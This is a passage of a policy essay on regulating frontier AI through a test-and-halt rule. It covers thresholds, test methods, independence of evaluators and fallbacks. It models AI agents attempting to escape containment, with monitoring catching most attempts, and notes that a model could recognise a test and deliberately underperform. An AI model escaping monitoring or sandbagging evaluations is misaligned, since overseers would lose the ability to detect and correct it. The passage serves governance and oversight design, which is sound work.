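| The harm to avoid, and how rare it must be | Legislature | The public bears the risk and can vote its members out |
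| The threshold in the test | Regulator | It will need frequent revision, with published reasons |
| The test method | Open working group at a standards body | Evaluators and company engineers know what makes a test misleading |
| Running the test | The company, then an evaluator that the regulator assigns | The company has the model first, but wants it to pass |
| Approving a return to use | Regulator | It did not build or test the model |
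| Appeal | Random panel of qualified people | It had no part in the earlier decisions |
| Emergency stop | Company security staff, or a minister for up to 14 days | Staff can act within minutes, and a minister can act if they won't |

Company researchers have a role in the method, the first test and the emergency stop. For the method, the law would have to let them show their results to the working group in confidence, even if their employer objects. The group's draft would then need the standards body's normal approval.

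The regulator needs technical evidence to turn the legislature's limit into a threshold. Suppose the legislature limits serious outside damage from internal use at one company to once in 1,000 years. The company runs a million agent tasks a year, and in ten of them the agent tries to escape. Monitoring stops nine in ten of the escapes that would otherwise succeed, and one in ten of the rest does serious damage. If the model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, the expected number of serious incidents is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, which just meets the limit.

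So the threshold is 1%, but it depends on estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the threshold would have to fall to 0.1%. The regulator should therefore publish the estimates along with the threshold, and any estimates the company supplies should be checked. The threshold will also need updating. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise a different kind of limit, on computing power, as often as every couple of months, which no parliament could manage.

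Evaluators estimate the success rate from a limited number of attempts, so any test will sometimes halt a safe model or miss a dangerous one. Two possible tests follow, both assuming that the attempts are independent.

| Test | Chance of halting a model that succeeds 1% of the time | Chance of halting a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 attempts, halt after any success | 95% | 26% |
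| 475 attempts, halt after two successes | 95% | 8% |

Both tests protect the public equally well against a model at the threshold, but the longer one stops far fewer models that are ten times safer. The working group can choose the longer test with permission only from those who pay for the extra attempts. Raising the 95% to 99% would be a decision about risk, so it belongs to the regulator.

Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may still be unable to perform the dangerous task outside the test. This would be a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a halt is temporary, and the company can end it by showing that its containment works. The burden of proof shifts to the company only after a bad result, which is a compromise with those who think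 developers should always have to prove safety first.

A clean result deserves less trust than Righetti suggests if the evaluators drew out the model's abilities poorly, or if the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The British institute has itself said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Monitoring should therefore continue after a clean result, and a significant change to the model should trigger a new test.

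The halt would stay in force during an appeal, and the panel would have ten working days to rule. Like the IAB, the panel could annul a decision but not replace it. The company could still go to court.

For emergencies, the reasoning comes close to a principle in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a largely Chinese group wrote with contributors from elsewhere. It recommends dividing responsibility according to who controls models and permissions, has the information and can respond. In its survey of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for matters such as controlling deployment and reporting incidents.

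### Where the arrangement could break

A company that dislikes a test result could withhold it, run the test again and report only a clean result. A model at the 1% threshold has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five secret tries and a 63% chance in twenty. The company should therefore have to register every run before it starts and keep records as it goes. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, the accountant Germer (2026) criticised the FRONTIER Act for not requiring such records, arguing that oversight would begin too late.

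The assigned evaluator would then repeat the test. To stop a company from submitting a weaker model, the evaluator could compare a hash of the file it received with one of the file running on the company's computers. All of this requires a legal right of access. Even then, an inspector would struggle to find a model the company had concealed, so protected reports from staff would still matter.

A government might dictate a finding because ministers want a favoured company's model to pass or an unpopular company's model to fail. The evaluator should therefore send its result to the legislature and the minister at the same time, and publish everything that would not help an attacker. The government could still change the threshold, but only openly and for every company.

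The Federation of American Scientists proposes a different safeguard for the American order. Research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. Because these centres depend on money from the Defense Department rather than AI companies, they would be a better check on developers than on the government. An institute in another country could repeat the test, but the White House could easily interrupt that, as it showed in September when it asked companies to keep new models from the British.

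**An evaluator depends on the company it tests.** In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it missed or tolerated a huge fraud. California's rule against payment by result would not have prevented that, since Andersen's fee did not formally depend on its opinion, but the firm could still lose a good customer if it objected.

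Under the halting rule, the regulator assigns the evaluator and pays it from a levy on all developers, so no company can drop an evaluator for being strict. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) likewise proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. A licence that lapses when an AI company buys the evaluator would deal with takeovers. Personal ties are harder to regulate. Making staff wait before joining a company they had tested would help, but it might drive good people out of a very small field.

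A working group may fail to agree on a test method by the date the rule takes effect. Postponing the rule, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems, rewards anyone who wanted no rule. Letting the regulator's officials write the method could reward those who expect officials to write a stricter one than the group would.

A better fallback would have two steps. The evaluation institute would publish an interim method well before the deadline, and it would apply for only one year after the deadline. If the group still had not agreed by the end of that year, independent chairs would choose among the remaining drafts and publish their reasons, much as the chairs of the EU's code of practice decided what went into each version. Neither side could be sure which draft the chairs would choose, so neither would gain much by stalling. Practitioners would support the chosen method less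 than one they had agreed on, and the group should be able to reopen it as soon as someone brings new evidence on the disputed point.
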